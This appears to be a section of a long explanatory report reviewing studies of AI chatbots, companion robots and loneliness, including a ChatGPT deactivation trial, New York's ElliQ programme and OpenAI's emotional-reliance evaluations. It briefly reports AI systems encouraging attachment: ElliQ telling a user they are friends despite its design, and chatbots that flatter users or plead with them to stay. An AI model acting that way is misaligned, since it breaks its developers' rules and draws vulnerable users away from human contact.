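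Both parts are small. The wellbeing score averaged answers to six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher therefore scored about 0.1 points lower on wellbeing, and time with others accounted for roughly 0.03 of that. For comparison, the average score would fall by about 0.03 if one person in five answered one of the six questions one point lower. People's wellbeing a year earlier predicted their final score far better than any measure of their chatbot use.

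Even when the average effect is small, some people may be affected more, and Character.AI's users spend more time with chatbots than most trial participants did. Their average answer in the first survey fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" a day, about as much as the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial spent. Few people who spend four hours a day with a companion took part in this research, so neither the averages nor the trials can show what happens to them.

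### Three histories that look the same

The final survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing all at once, so it cannot establish the order in which they changed. At least three different years could leave Tomasz with the same answers:

1. He enjoys the chatbot so much that he turns down invitations, and after some months without company he feels worse.
2. He loses his job and with it the colleagues he used to see every day. He feels worse and fills the empty hours with the chatbot.
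3. He becomes depressed. Seeing people is an effort, so he stops, and the chatbot is the one conversation he can still face.

In every case he ends the year as a heavy user who sees few people and has low wellbeing. Only the first case is displacement. In the other two, taking the chatbot away would not bring back his colleagues or cure his depression, and might leave him worse off.

The researchers adjusted for people's wellbeing and chatbot use at the start of the year. This accounts for people who were unhappy all along, but not for anything that happened between the surveys. Tomasz, for example, could have given the same answers at the start of all three years. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not adjust for earlier contact or tell whether it had fallen, as displacement would require. Some heavy users may have spent little time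 with others for years before they first opened the app.

A link between early chatbot use and the final wellbeing score would be better evidence, because the use came first. But early use had no reliable link with that score once the researchers had allowed for later use. They also simulated what measuring use partway through the year might have shown, by blending people's first and last answers. The link with wellbeing grew weaker as the blend relied more on the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most, but the same pattern could appear if a recent event, such as losing a job, had changed both use and wellbeing.

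### Who came back

Nearly two-thirds of the original 1,182 participants did not answer the second survey. Most of them were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, so they may have left for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But happier people and heavier users were less likely to return. Each additional standard deviation of wellbeing in the first survey lowered the odds of returning by about 27 percent, and each additional standard deviation of intensity of use lowered them by about 37 percent.

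Life satisfaction among Character.AI users averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this difference exaggerates any decline over the year. The second average includes only the people who returned, and they were less happy to begin with than the full group in the first survey.

Dropout can even create a link between use and wellbeing where there was none. Imagine 400 users, 200 light and 200 heavy, with half of each group happy and half unhappy, so that use and happiness are unrelated. Now suppose that people return at these rates:

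| | Unhappy | Happy | Unhappy share of those who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light users** | 60 of 100 return | 40 of 100 return | 60% |
| **Heavy users** | 40 of 100 return | 20 of 100 return | 67% |

Most of the happy heavy users don't return, so among the people who do, heavy users are more often unhappy, even though nobody's happiness has changed. In the Character.AI study, happy heavy users were also the least likely to return, and they accounted for the positive link between intensity and wellbeing in the first survey.

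The researchers used a standard correction for dropout, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning. Together with the allowance for earlier wellbeing and use, it should remove much of the distortion that those answers can predict. It cannot correct for later events that affect people's lives as well as their willingness to fill in a survey, such as a new relationship that leaves someone happier, less interested in chatbots and too busy to reply.

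### Asking users whether AI has displaced people

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by asking users directly. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used a companion app. They rated, for example, how far they agreed that chatting with AI had led them to arrange fewer in-person meetings. The average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale, so the typical user didn't clearly agree or disagree.

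Heavier users agreed more (a correlation of 0.44), and people who agreed more were lonelier (0.36). Xiao estimates that this perceived displacement accounts for about a third of the link between companion use and loneliness.

The survey also measured how often people saw friends or family in person each week, which was only weakly related to companion use (−0.11). Heavy users were much more likely to believe that AI had taken time from their friends than to report seeing their friends less often. They could still be right if they had unusually full social lives before they began. But people may also blame the app for a year of little socializing that had other causes. The loneliest people may have the strongest reason to look for an explanation, which would link loneliness to this belief even if AI had taken no time from their friends.

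Some users who notice that they talk to friends less may also be part of a wider decline that started before they had chatbots. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl combined 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people wore devices that recorded short snatches of their day, the Association for Psychological Science reports. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28 percent over the whole period. Pfeifer suspects that messaging has replaced some of that talk.

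Xiao found that perceived displacement was associated with loneliness mainly among people who define themselves through their close relationships. Among people who do this least, the indirect link with loneliness was not significant. If this holds up, two people could give up the same number of evenings with friends, and the loss would show up mainly in the loneliness score of the one who cared more about those evenings.

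To test whether heavy use causes any of this, researchers can ask existing users to stop and choose at random who stops first, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT. They can hardly assign anyone to years of heavy use, and more surveys of the same kind would not settle the question. A trial that assigns volunteers ten minutes a day would not settle it either, because people who start using a chatbot for a study may respond differently from people who have come to rely on one.

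## What happened when ChatGPT users stopped for two weeks

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, assigning 306 of them at random to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person.

Few of the participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. If AI use had reduced these people's contact with others, it was mostly not because they were using a chatbot as a friend.

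### Why take AI away instead of handing it out

Most of the trials so far gave a chatbot to people who might not otherwise have used one, so they show what happens in the first few weeks. A *deactivation experiment* takes the product away from people who already use it habitually. Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that AI assistants were already common when her team planned the study, and that the team wanted to learn about sustained use. The design also avoids the main weakness of surveys, because people are assigned to stop at random rather than stopping for reasons such as loneliness or a lost job.

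The team took the idea of giving the control group a short break, in this case one day, from Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025). In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, they paid people to leave those platforms for either six weeks or one. If the control group carries on as normal, its members may guess that they are only there for comparison, and answer differently or drop out. A short break makes this less likely because both groups have to give something up.

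A browser extension enforced the break by blocking 36 AI websites and checking each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It could have missed someone using a rival assistant on their phone, though the researchers also asked people whether they had cheated. People assigned to stop for two weeks earned an $80 bonus if they kept to it, and those assigned to stop for a single day earned $5.71. Of those who finished the study, 92 percent kept to the one-day break and 81 percent to the two-week one. The main analysis compares people by assigned group, whether or not they kept to the break, so the cheating probably makes the effect of stopping look smaller than it is.

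### Small changes in loneliness and contact

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. Each figure is an average over the break, except the one for loneliness after the break.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
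| Number of social interactions each day | +0.15 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 (could be chance) |

Zhao and colleagues do not convert these figures into points on the questionnaires. A standard deviation on the full UCLA Loneliness Scale is often about ten points. On that basis, loneliness fell by about one point more in the two-week group during the break, which is one step on one of the twenty questions. The later difference would be a little over one and a half points.

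The estimate is also uncertain. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points. The researchers had planned a study large enough to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. They also changed their main statistical model after preregistering the study, but the preregistered model gave estimates of similar size.

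The average difference between the groups in time spent socialising could be due to chance, even though the paper's abstract describes the increase as significant. However, the gap clearly widened during the break, by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over two weeks. That would make sense if people needed a while to start calling on each other again, and it means that a break of three or four days might have shown very little.

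Participants who stopped using ChatGPT reported working no longer than the control group and seeing more people. It was reasonable to expect the opposite, because an assistant that speeds up chores should leave people more time for their friends. But the researchers did not measure how much work people got done, so some participants may have done less.

The break made no detectable difference to people's mood or general wellbeing, so an evaluator who looked only at those measures would have concluded that stopping had no effect.

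### Asking Marta about the tap

At the end of the break, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, and used a language model to sort the answers by theme. About 42 percent described an improvement, about 42 percent described little or no change, and 9 percent described a worsening or mixed changes. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting an AI.

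Zhao and colleagues propose that practical questions like these often also keep people in touch. Suppose Tomasz's kitchen tap starts dripping. ChatGPT tells him within seconds that the washer has probably worn out, and how to replace it. Without ChatGPT, he might ask Marta, who works at the next loading bay and has done up her own flat. Her answer is worse, because she can't remember what size of washer he needs, but she offers to lend him a spanner. When he returns it on Tuesday, she asks whether the tap still drips. A month later, when she needs help getting a sofa up the stairs, she feels able to ask him.

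ChatGPT gave him the better plumbing advice, but he missed out on the spanner, the conversation on Tuesday and the sofa. Marta lost the chance to be useful to a new colleague, and giving support may help relieve loneliness.

Even exchanges that lead to nothing further can be worth having. In 2014 Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn, who later worked on the trial with Sam, asked some coffee shop customers to chat with the barista and others to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted left in a better mood and with a stronger sense of belonging.

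But Tomasz lost human contact over the tap only if he would otherwise have asked Marta. If he would have watched a video, ChatGPT just replaced the video. People were already using search engines for many of the questions they once asked a neighbour. Zhao and colleagues think the new element is the range of tasks that one assistant can handle.

Participants' accounts support this mechanism less than one might expect. Only 7.7 percent of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that would otherwise have come from AI. If those people accounted for the whole average effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations on average (0.10 / 0.077), or some thirteen points on the UCLA scale. That is too large a fall to expect from asking people for everyday help, so either many more participants turned to others without mentioning it, or other changes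 mattered too. Nineteen percent described seeking out more interaction in general, 9.2 percent had more free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5 percent felt more present in conversations. The researchers analysed these answers only for the two-week group, so we don't know how many people in the control group would have described similar changes.

An exploratory mediation analysis suggests that both the quantity and the quality of people's social contact helped reduce loneliness. More time socialising after one week accounted for a fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations by the end, and greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for a fall of 0.054. The researchers measured contact a week before the final loneliness score, so the order of events fits this explanation. But as in the studies of feeling heard and of flattery, they could not randomise the intermediate step,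 and people whose social lives were improving for some other reason would produce the same pattern.

### What measures of companionship miss

If practical help displaces human contact, most ways of monitoring AI companionship would miss the effect. A classifier that sorts conversations by topic would file the one about the dripping tap under practical guidance. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.8 percent, while relationships and personal reflection came up in 1.9 percent of messages. Tomasz would truthfully tell a pollster that he doesn't use ChatGPT for company. A test for relationship-seeking behaviour would miss the effect too, because a reply about washers needn't express affection.

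Changing how a chatbot talks may not fix this problem. If a developer removed the flattery, the claims to have feelings and the pleas to stay, Tomasz would still have no reason to ask Marta, because the coldest model in the month-long British trial could have answered his question as well as the warmest one.

Ratings of helpfulness don't solve this problem either. In that trial, they looked like a better training target than ratings of engagement because warmth did not inflate them. But here the help itself replaces the conversation, so a more useful answer leaves less reason to ask anyone else. Tomasz would be right to give the reply a thumbs-up, but his rating wouldn't show that it had replaced a conversation.

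Asking him about the loss wouldn't work well either, since he can't report a conversation he never had. Detecting the loss requires a comparison with similar people who don't have the assistant, like the one in this experiment.

### Other explanations for the result

Participants knew how long their break was. The one-day control may have disguised the study's purpose, but people who had gone two weeks without ChatGPT had more reason to believe the break had helped them. If they had simply been giving favourable answers, they would probably have reported better moods too, but they did not. This is evidence against a general wish to please, but weaker evidence against the possibility that they guessed the study was about seeing people and answered accordingly.

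Two weeks after the break, people in the longer-break group reported using AI considerably less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people agreed to share showed no reliable difference. Their reports may therefore no longer have matched what they did, and every measure of their social lives relied on such reports. The lower loneliness at follow-up could mean that they had kept up new habits with other people, or that completing the break influenced how they described themselves afterwards.

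A break from AI may also reduce people's screen time or leave them pleased with themselves for managing it. At the follow-up, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group. A trial in which some people gave up AI and others gave up something comparably useful, such as web search, would help separate the effects of losing AI from those of giving up any useful tool.

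The participants were not typical users. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people, of whom 1,250 met the criteria and 625 took part. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People whose jobs depend on ChatGPT would probably have wanted more, so the results describe people who would give it up for a fairly small payment, perhaps including some who already wanted a break from it.

Dropout is another problem. The control group's short break was meant to keep both groups equally willing to continue, but 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74 percent of the control group. If the control participants who left were those whose social lives were getting busier, the longer break would look more beneficial than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to account for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only use what they knew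 about the people who left.

### Earlier experiments on quitting social media

Similar experiments on social media give reason to expect only modest effects. Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 users before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks instead of one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

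They did not measure loneliness, and the results of social media trials that did are mixed. Hansen, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Digital bridges to social connection*, reviewed five trials of cutting down on social media and found signs of a benefit that were not statistically significant. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a trial in which even four weeks of abstinence made no difference to loneliness, and *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites another in which loneliness rose during the break.

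One reason for the disagreement may be that people use social media to reach each other, so someone who quits Instagram loses messages from friends as well as a distraction. Quitting ChatGPT removes no human contact, so it is more plausible that doing so would reduce loneliness.

In the social media research, Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use and found that most of the time people saved by staying off Facebook, and all of the time they saved by staying off Instagram, went to other apps. Earlier experiments relied on self-reports, which had not made this clear. Zhao and colleagues also relied on self-reports, so a record of phone use would be useful in the next trial.

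### From a two-week break to years of use

A two-week break may exaggerate the effect of everyday ChatGPT use. People have not yet found substitutes for it in that time, so they ask whoever is nearby. After six months, they might be back to using search engines and manuals, and asking other people no more often than before the break.

The trial may also understate the effect. Tomasz can only ask people he still knows, and if he hasn't asked anyone for three years, two weeks is little time to start. The people around him also have ChatGPT, and some may tell him to ask it. A trial in which a few scattered people stop cannot show what would happen in a workplace where everyone stopped.

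Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which fits the idea that reliance on AI builds up over the years. But people weren't randomly assigned to join early or late, and those who joined early probably differ in other ways. The effect did not vary significantly with daily use (p = 0.965). If the harm came from hours spent with a chatbot, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The study found no such pattern, which fits better with ChatGPT replacing particular occasions to talk to someone. That may depend more on what people ask it than on how long they use it.

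## Companions for people with little human contact

The people who gave up ChatGPT could ask a relative for a recipe instead, but Monica Perez, 66, had nobody so close at hand. She often spent weeks or months alone after moving to a flat in Beacon, New York, far from her friends and family, according to The New York Times' *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). An AI companion seems to displace very little human contact for someone like Perez.

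The case for AI companions is strongest for people with little human contact. In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) began giving older people ElliQ, a talking robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. ElliQ looks like a small table lamp next to a tablet. It turns towards whoever enters the room, remembers what they tell it and starts conversations itself.

### New York's ElliQ programme

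In budget testimony, NYSOFA described ElliQ as a way to reduce isolation and loneliness, improve people's connections with others and promote their health.

County case managers chose the users. Government Technology's *New York to Bring Companion Robots to Seniors' Homes* reports that they considered people's age, interest in the robot and assessed level of isolation. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) quotes one screening question, "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?", and reports that people with dementia were not eligible.

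By mid-2024 New York had handed out about 900 robots, and the programme had grown from a pilot into a regular budget item of about $700,000 a year. In August 2026 the company said older New Yorkers could still get ElliQ free through NYSOFA (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Forget Gen Z*). Other states have followed. Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that in March 2026 Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pay for the robot.

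### The 95 percent figure

In August 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, announced their results under the headline *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. The 95 percent is the share of users who called the robot "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being", according to a NYSOFA report quoted by The New York Times. If loneliness itself had fallen by 95 percent, someone who scored 60 on the UCLA scale would have dropped to 22, two points above the lowest possible score.

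*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) explains where such figures come from. Several of its authors work for Intuition Robotics, including the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler. New York's figure came from 107 people who had had the robot for at least thirty days. Some of them were also among 173 users from several programmes whose answers the company had already published.

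Intuition Robotics says in *The Results Are In* (2023) that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9 percent of those 173 people. Broadbent and colleagues report that 80 percent of the same people agreed or strongly agreed that having the robot there made them less lonely. The higher figure probably includes people who agreed only slightly. The question was about how people felt in the robot's company, which is closer to momentary loneliness than to general loneliness. Broadbent and colleagues give no loneliness scores from before the robot arrived.

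The robot also asked the questions itself. Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow, told The New York Times that ElliQ calls her "Peanut" and she calls it "Sweetie". Someone that fond of the robot would probably find it hard to say no when it asks whether it has been good company.

The company approached 278 ElliQ users, and the 173 who answered had used the robot on more days than the 105 who did not. Of those who answered, 80 percent felt less lonely. If none of the 105 did, the share would fall to 50 percent. That is the worst case for the users approached, but the company did not ask anyone who gave up on the robot within a month.

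The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a control group. In De Freitas's week-long study, people who only filled in questionnaires also became less lonely, and a recently widowed person may feel better after six months with or without a robot. Elizabeth Broadbent told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company had "primarily run" the study and that a randomised trial should come next. Demaitre's article also mentions randomised controls, but the paper reports none. New York could have created a control group by drawing lots for who got a robot first and comparing them with those still waiting, since just over 300 of a planned 834 robots had reached their users by September 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

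In a Washington pilot of the social robot ElliQ, the results varied widely with the wording of the question. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*, 95 percent of participants reported less loneliness, but only 43 percent said they felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the robot's presence and its links to family, friends and services.

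ElliQ may still help. De Freitas's experiments make it quite believable that a machine that acts caring relieves loneliness while it is talking, and Elicati says she might have "lost her mind" without hers. When she fell, ElliQ heard her and rang a neighbour, then her daughter. Broadbent and colleagues report that 56 percent of users felt the robot helped them connect with other people. This figure is the most relevant to New York's aim of improving connections, though nobody counted calls or visits.

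### PARO, the robot seal

PARO, a much simpler robot, has been tested in better trials. It is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal that moves its flippers and coos when people stroke it or speak to it. In 2013 Hayley Robinson, Broadbent and two colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care home to twice-weekly sessions with PARO or to the home's other activities. After twelve weeks, loneliness had fallen in the PARO group compared with the control group. More residents also joined in conversations about the seal than about the home's resident dog.

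It is less clear how much of this requires a robot. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study that gave 30 residents with dementia either PARO or a stuffed lion. They talked more to PARO, but in both groups they interacted more with staff. In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a larger Australian trial of 415 residents with dementia, in which some got PARO and others got the same seal switched off. People engaged more with the working version, but it did no better on a standard measure of agitation.

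Someone also tends to accompany PARO. In *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, a person carried the seal into residents' rooms and logged what happened. One man opened his arms to it and asked, "What have you been doing with yourself?" He plainly enjoyed seeing the seal, but he was also getting a visit from the person who brought it.

PARO's results provide little evidence about ElliQ, because a robot can start a conversation between residents only when they are together, and New York gives ElliQ to people who live alone.

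### Students who credited Replika with saving them

Young people can also be very lonely. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 90 percent of them were lonely according to a standard scale. De Freitas cites the survey's finding that 3 percent of the users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Those 30 people brought it up without being asked.

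If even a few of these users are right, this matters more than the small average changes in loneliness or satisfaction in the trials. But they cannot know what would have happened without Replika, since a suicidal crisis often passes or someone else steps in. The survey also covered only people who had used the app for at least a month. It missed anyone who had tried it in a crisis, got nothing from it and left, and anyone who had died. The 3 percent therefore cannot be used to estimate how many lives Replika saves or be compared with the number of people a chatbot has harmed.

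Most of these students had someone in their lives. Although they were lonely, on average they felt they had a fair amount of support from other people. Their experience is evidence that a chatbot may help at a bad moment, but a widow whom no one visits is in a different situation.

### Is the alternative really nobody?

The argument for giving that widow the robot is that withholding it will not bring her a visitor, so she would be lonely for the sake of a principle. Even Bloom makes an exception for people like her, who cannot act on their loneliness.

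The argument holds as long as nobody would otherwise have come, which is hard to establish. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a senior housing complex in Elmira, told WAMC that she liked the complex's bingo nights but liked the robot ElliQ better than the people she played with. One Thursday she stayed in to talk to it. She also had a neighbour who volunteered to look in on her and had signed her up for the robot. In *Alone Together* (2011), the psychologist Sherry Turkle warned of this progression, in which people accept a machine because it is better than nothing and then come to prefer it to each other.

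Lipham chose to skip bingo, but users can also lose human contact because other people withdraw, which users don't control. Suppose Tomasz's mother lives alone and he rings her every Sunday, partly because he worries that she speaks to nobody all week. After she gets an ElliQ, she sounds more cheerful, so he worries less and starts to miss some Sundays. She now has less human contact than before, even though she hasn't turned anyone down.

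Public services can do the same. Advocates usually promise that robots in aged care will free staff to sit and talk. In a 2006 paper, *In the hands of machines?*, Robert and Linda Sparrow predicted that economic pressure would lead managers to employ fewer staff instead.

Loneliness can signal to other people that someone needs help, and a robot that relieves it can remove that signal. NYSOFA, for example, uses questions about loneliness to find people who need help. If ElliQ makes someone feel known, her answers improve, and a case manager with a long list may reasonably send the next human visitor to somebody else, even if she still has little human contact.

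New York has a long waiting list for services for older people. In *Written Testimony of Rebecca Preve*, Preve (2026) asked the state legislature for money on behalf of the county agencies that look after them. The services with waiting lists include friendly visiting, in which someone comes round to chat, and telephone reassurance, in which someone rings regularly. The table compares these two services with the ElliQ rollout.

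| Service | People | Cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ, per year of the rollout | 834 planned | $700,000 | about $840 |
| Friendly visiting, to clear the waiting list | 1,461 | $452,910 | $310 |
| Telephone reassurance, to clear the waiting list | 662 | $205,220 | $310 |

By these figures, the state could offer a visitor or a caller to everyone on both lists for $658,130, less than ElliQ costs for a year. The comparison is rough because Preve was lobbying for the money, visitors may be hard to find at any price, and a weekly visit covers only one day in seven. But for about 2,000 people, "nobody would otherwise come" is true partly because of how the state chooses to spend its money. Callers may benefit too, since telephone volunteers became less lonely in the trial by Jiang and colleagues.

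There is no evidence that ElliQ caused the shortage. Clearing all the waiting lists would cost about $75 million, and cancelling the robots would pay for less than 1 percent of that. NYSOFA's *Enacted State Budget Invests in Healthy Aging, Affordability and Opportunity* reports that the 2026–27 budget continues $68 million in funding for people waiting for services. Preve says that existing clients already use up the earlier money. The Sparrows' prediction remains unproven in New York. To test it, researchers would have to compare the number of human visits in counties that adopted the robots with the number in counties that did not. A trial that randomly assigned robots to individuals would not test it, because a county would cut its visiting service for everyone at once.

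Intuition Robotics' current pitch for ElliQ is some reason to make that comparison soon. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to shift its pitch from what the robot does for older adults to what it does for whoever pays, "measured in ROI" (return on investment). A state saves money when someone spends another year at home instead of in a nursing home, and that is often what the person wants too. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) reports that a Washington woman with an ElliQ and a medical alert watch felt confident enough to cancel her move to an assisted living facility near her daughter. An insurer would count her decision as a success, and she might agree, but the insurer would not count the visits she and her daughter could have had.

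### Who gains and who bears the risk

A 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* is titled *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, and New York's programme might have that effect. Someone with friends and money can treat a companion as an extra and drop it when it becomes tiresome. Preve describes the average client of the county agencies as a woman in her early eighties on a low income who lives alone and has at least four chronic conditions. Most of her conversation in a day could easily be with ElliQ.

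People with little human contact have the most to gain from an AI companion and the most to lose if it goes wrong. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible to a companion that seems to need looking after, because they have few others to care for. Skuler told WAMC that he designed ElliQ to make clear that it is a robot and "not your friend". But Elicati recalls that when it proposed nicknames, it told her, "Dorothy, I think we're friends now."

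A free robot reduces one inequality, because private customers pay $250 to join and at least $40 a month, which many of the agencies' clients could not afford. The risk is a system in which people who can pay get human company and everyone else gets a machine. People with greater need also do not necessarily benefit more. Among Character.AI users, companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing whether people had many close contacts or few.

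People with little human contact also have more to lose if the company behind their companion fails. Jibo, a similar-looking home robot from 2014, built up a small and devoted following before it shut down a few years later. A similar shutdown would matter more to someone like Perez, who would be alone in a silent flat again, than to an owner with a full life.

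## Rules against replacing human contact

ElliQ's maker designed it to make clear that it was not a friend, but it still told Dorothy Elicati that it thought they were friends. An AI may not follow the rules its company writes for how it should treat people, and the company has even less control over whether those people keep seeing their friends. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless published rules on how their models should deal with users' relationships, and China and California have passed laws on AI companions.

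### OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. Emotional reliance includes cases where people seem to be attached only to the model, at the expense of their relationships with other people, their wellbeing or their duties. Strong attachment alone doesn't meet this definition, so a woman who talks to ChatGPT every evening but still meets her friends would probably fall outside it.

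OpenAI turned this definition into a *taxonomy*, a detailed guide that describes such conversations and the replies the company does and does not want. Outside experts reviewed the guide, and OpenAI used it to train and score the model.

The company published a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The reply thanks the user and says the model is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those things. It adds that real people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond words on a screen. It then asks what makes talking to the model feel easier than talking to people.

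This is much better than agreeing that people are a disappointment. But the model also says it is "really glad" that the user enjoys their conversations, mentions that it is available at any time, and ends with a question that invites another message. A reward model like Chai's, trained to predict whether the user writes back, might well give this reply a high score. The question could still be useful, for example if the user answers that his flatmates laugh at him, but the reply alone doesn't show whether he will speak to anyone afterwards.

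OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week (1,500 per million) and 0.03 percent of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that such a rare pattern is hard to count. For example, if a detector found 1,200 of those 1,500 users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would flag about 2,200 people per million, nearly half of them by mistake.

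The estimate also covers only what people reveal in their chats. Tomasz has never told his chatbot that he prefers it to his sister, or that he turned down two invitations from colleagues, so the estimate would not include him even if he hardly saw them. It would also leave out most people who found their friends only a little less satisfying, as in the three-week trial of flattering AI.

### Three estimates of the improvement

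OpenAI reports three results for emotional reliance, which differ in who judged the replies and which older model they were compared with.

| Who judged the replies | Older model | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, estimating from recent real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke the policy |
| Automated graders, on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | Compliance up from 50% to 97% |
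| Clinicians, on 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The automated score improved most. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it rose from 0.507 to 0.976, which means that failures fell by about 95 percent. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and almost any other model would look better on tests chosen that way. The updated model did learn to handle those cases, but the size of the gain depends partly on how OpenAI chose them.

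The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5, or the clinicians may have reviewed harder cases. They may also have objected to replies that the automated graders would have passed.

The clinicians often disagreed with each other as well. Across the three problem areas, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and statisticians often correct for this with

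κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where *p* is the share of replies on which two raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater disapproves of half the replies, *c* is 0.5, and agreement of 74 percent gives κ = 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each disapproves of only a fifth of them, *c* is 0.68 and κ falls to 0.19. OpenAI does not publish those shares, but it calls the reliability "fair".

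Experts could disagree about the sample reply. One might think the closing question helps a lonely person talk about what has gone wrong with other people, and another might think it keeps him typing. A score of 97 percent therefore means that the graders found that share of the replies consistent with OpenAI's written policy, not that clinicians would approve of as many.

### Invented prompts and real users

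OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests, and a release in July 2026 showed how much the score depends on where the test prompts come from. GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini are voice models that can listen while they speak. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares them with the models behind its previous voice mode on two sets of prompts. For the synthetic set, OpenAI generated text from its safety policies and converted it to speech. The other set came from recordings that users had agreed to share. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

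| Emotional reliance score | Previous model | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Larger model, real users' prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Smaller model, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Smaller model, real users' prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 was not statistically significant, so the new model may be no worse than the old one with real users. But its large gain on synthetic prompts was not visible on real ones. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior", and explains that real users' prompts are often more ambiguous, come with longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model.

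The larger model improved on self-harm with both kinds of prompts, from 0.72 to 0.98 with synthetic ones and from 0.89 to 0.96 with real ones. On mental health, as on emotional reliance, it improved only with synthetic prompts.

A likely reason is that people often reveal an intention to self-harm in a single message, while reliance builds up over many ordinary conversations. "Talk to you tomorrow" is harmless from someone on the way to dinner with friends, but more worrying from someone who has spoken to nobody else all week. A policy can describe the second person, and a prompt written from that policy will tend to make the problem explicit, which real users seldom do.

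### Do compliant replies lead to more human contact?

The scores in OpenAI's announcement and in both system cards measure replies. None of the three documents reports whether people who received compliant replies saw their friends more or valued them more. Compliance is therefore another proxy, and it could rise while human contact stayed the same.

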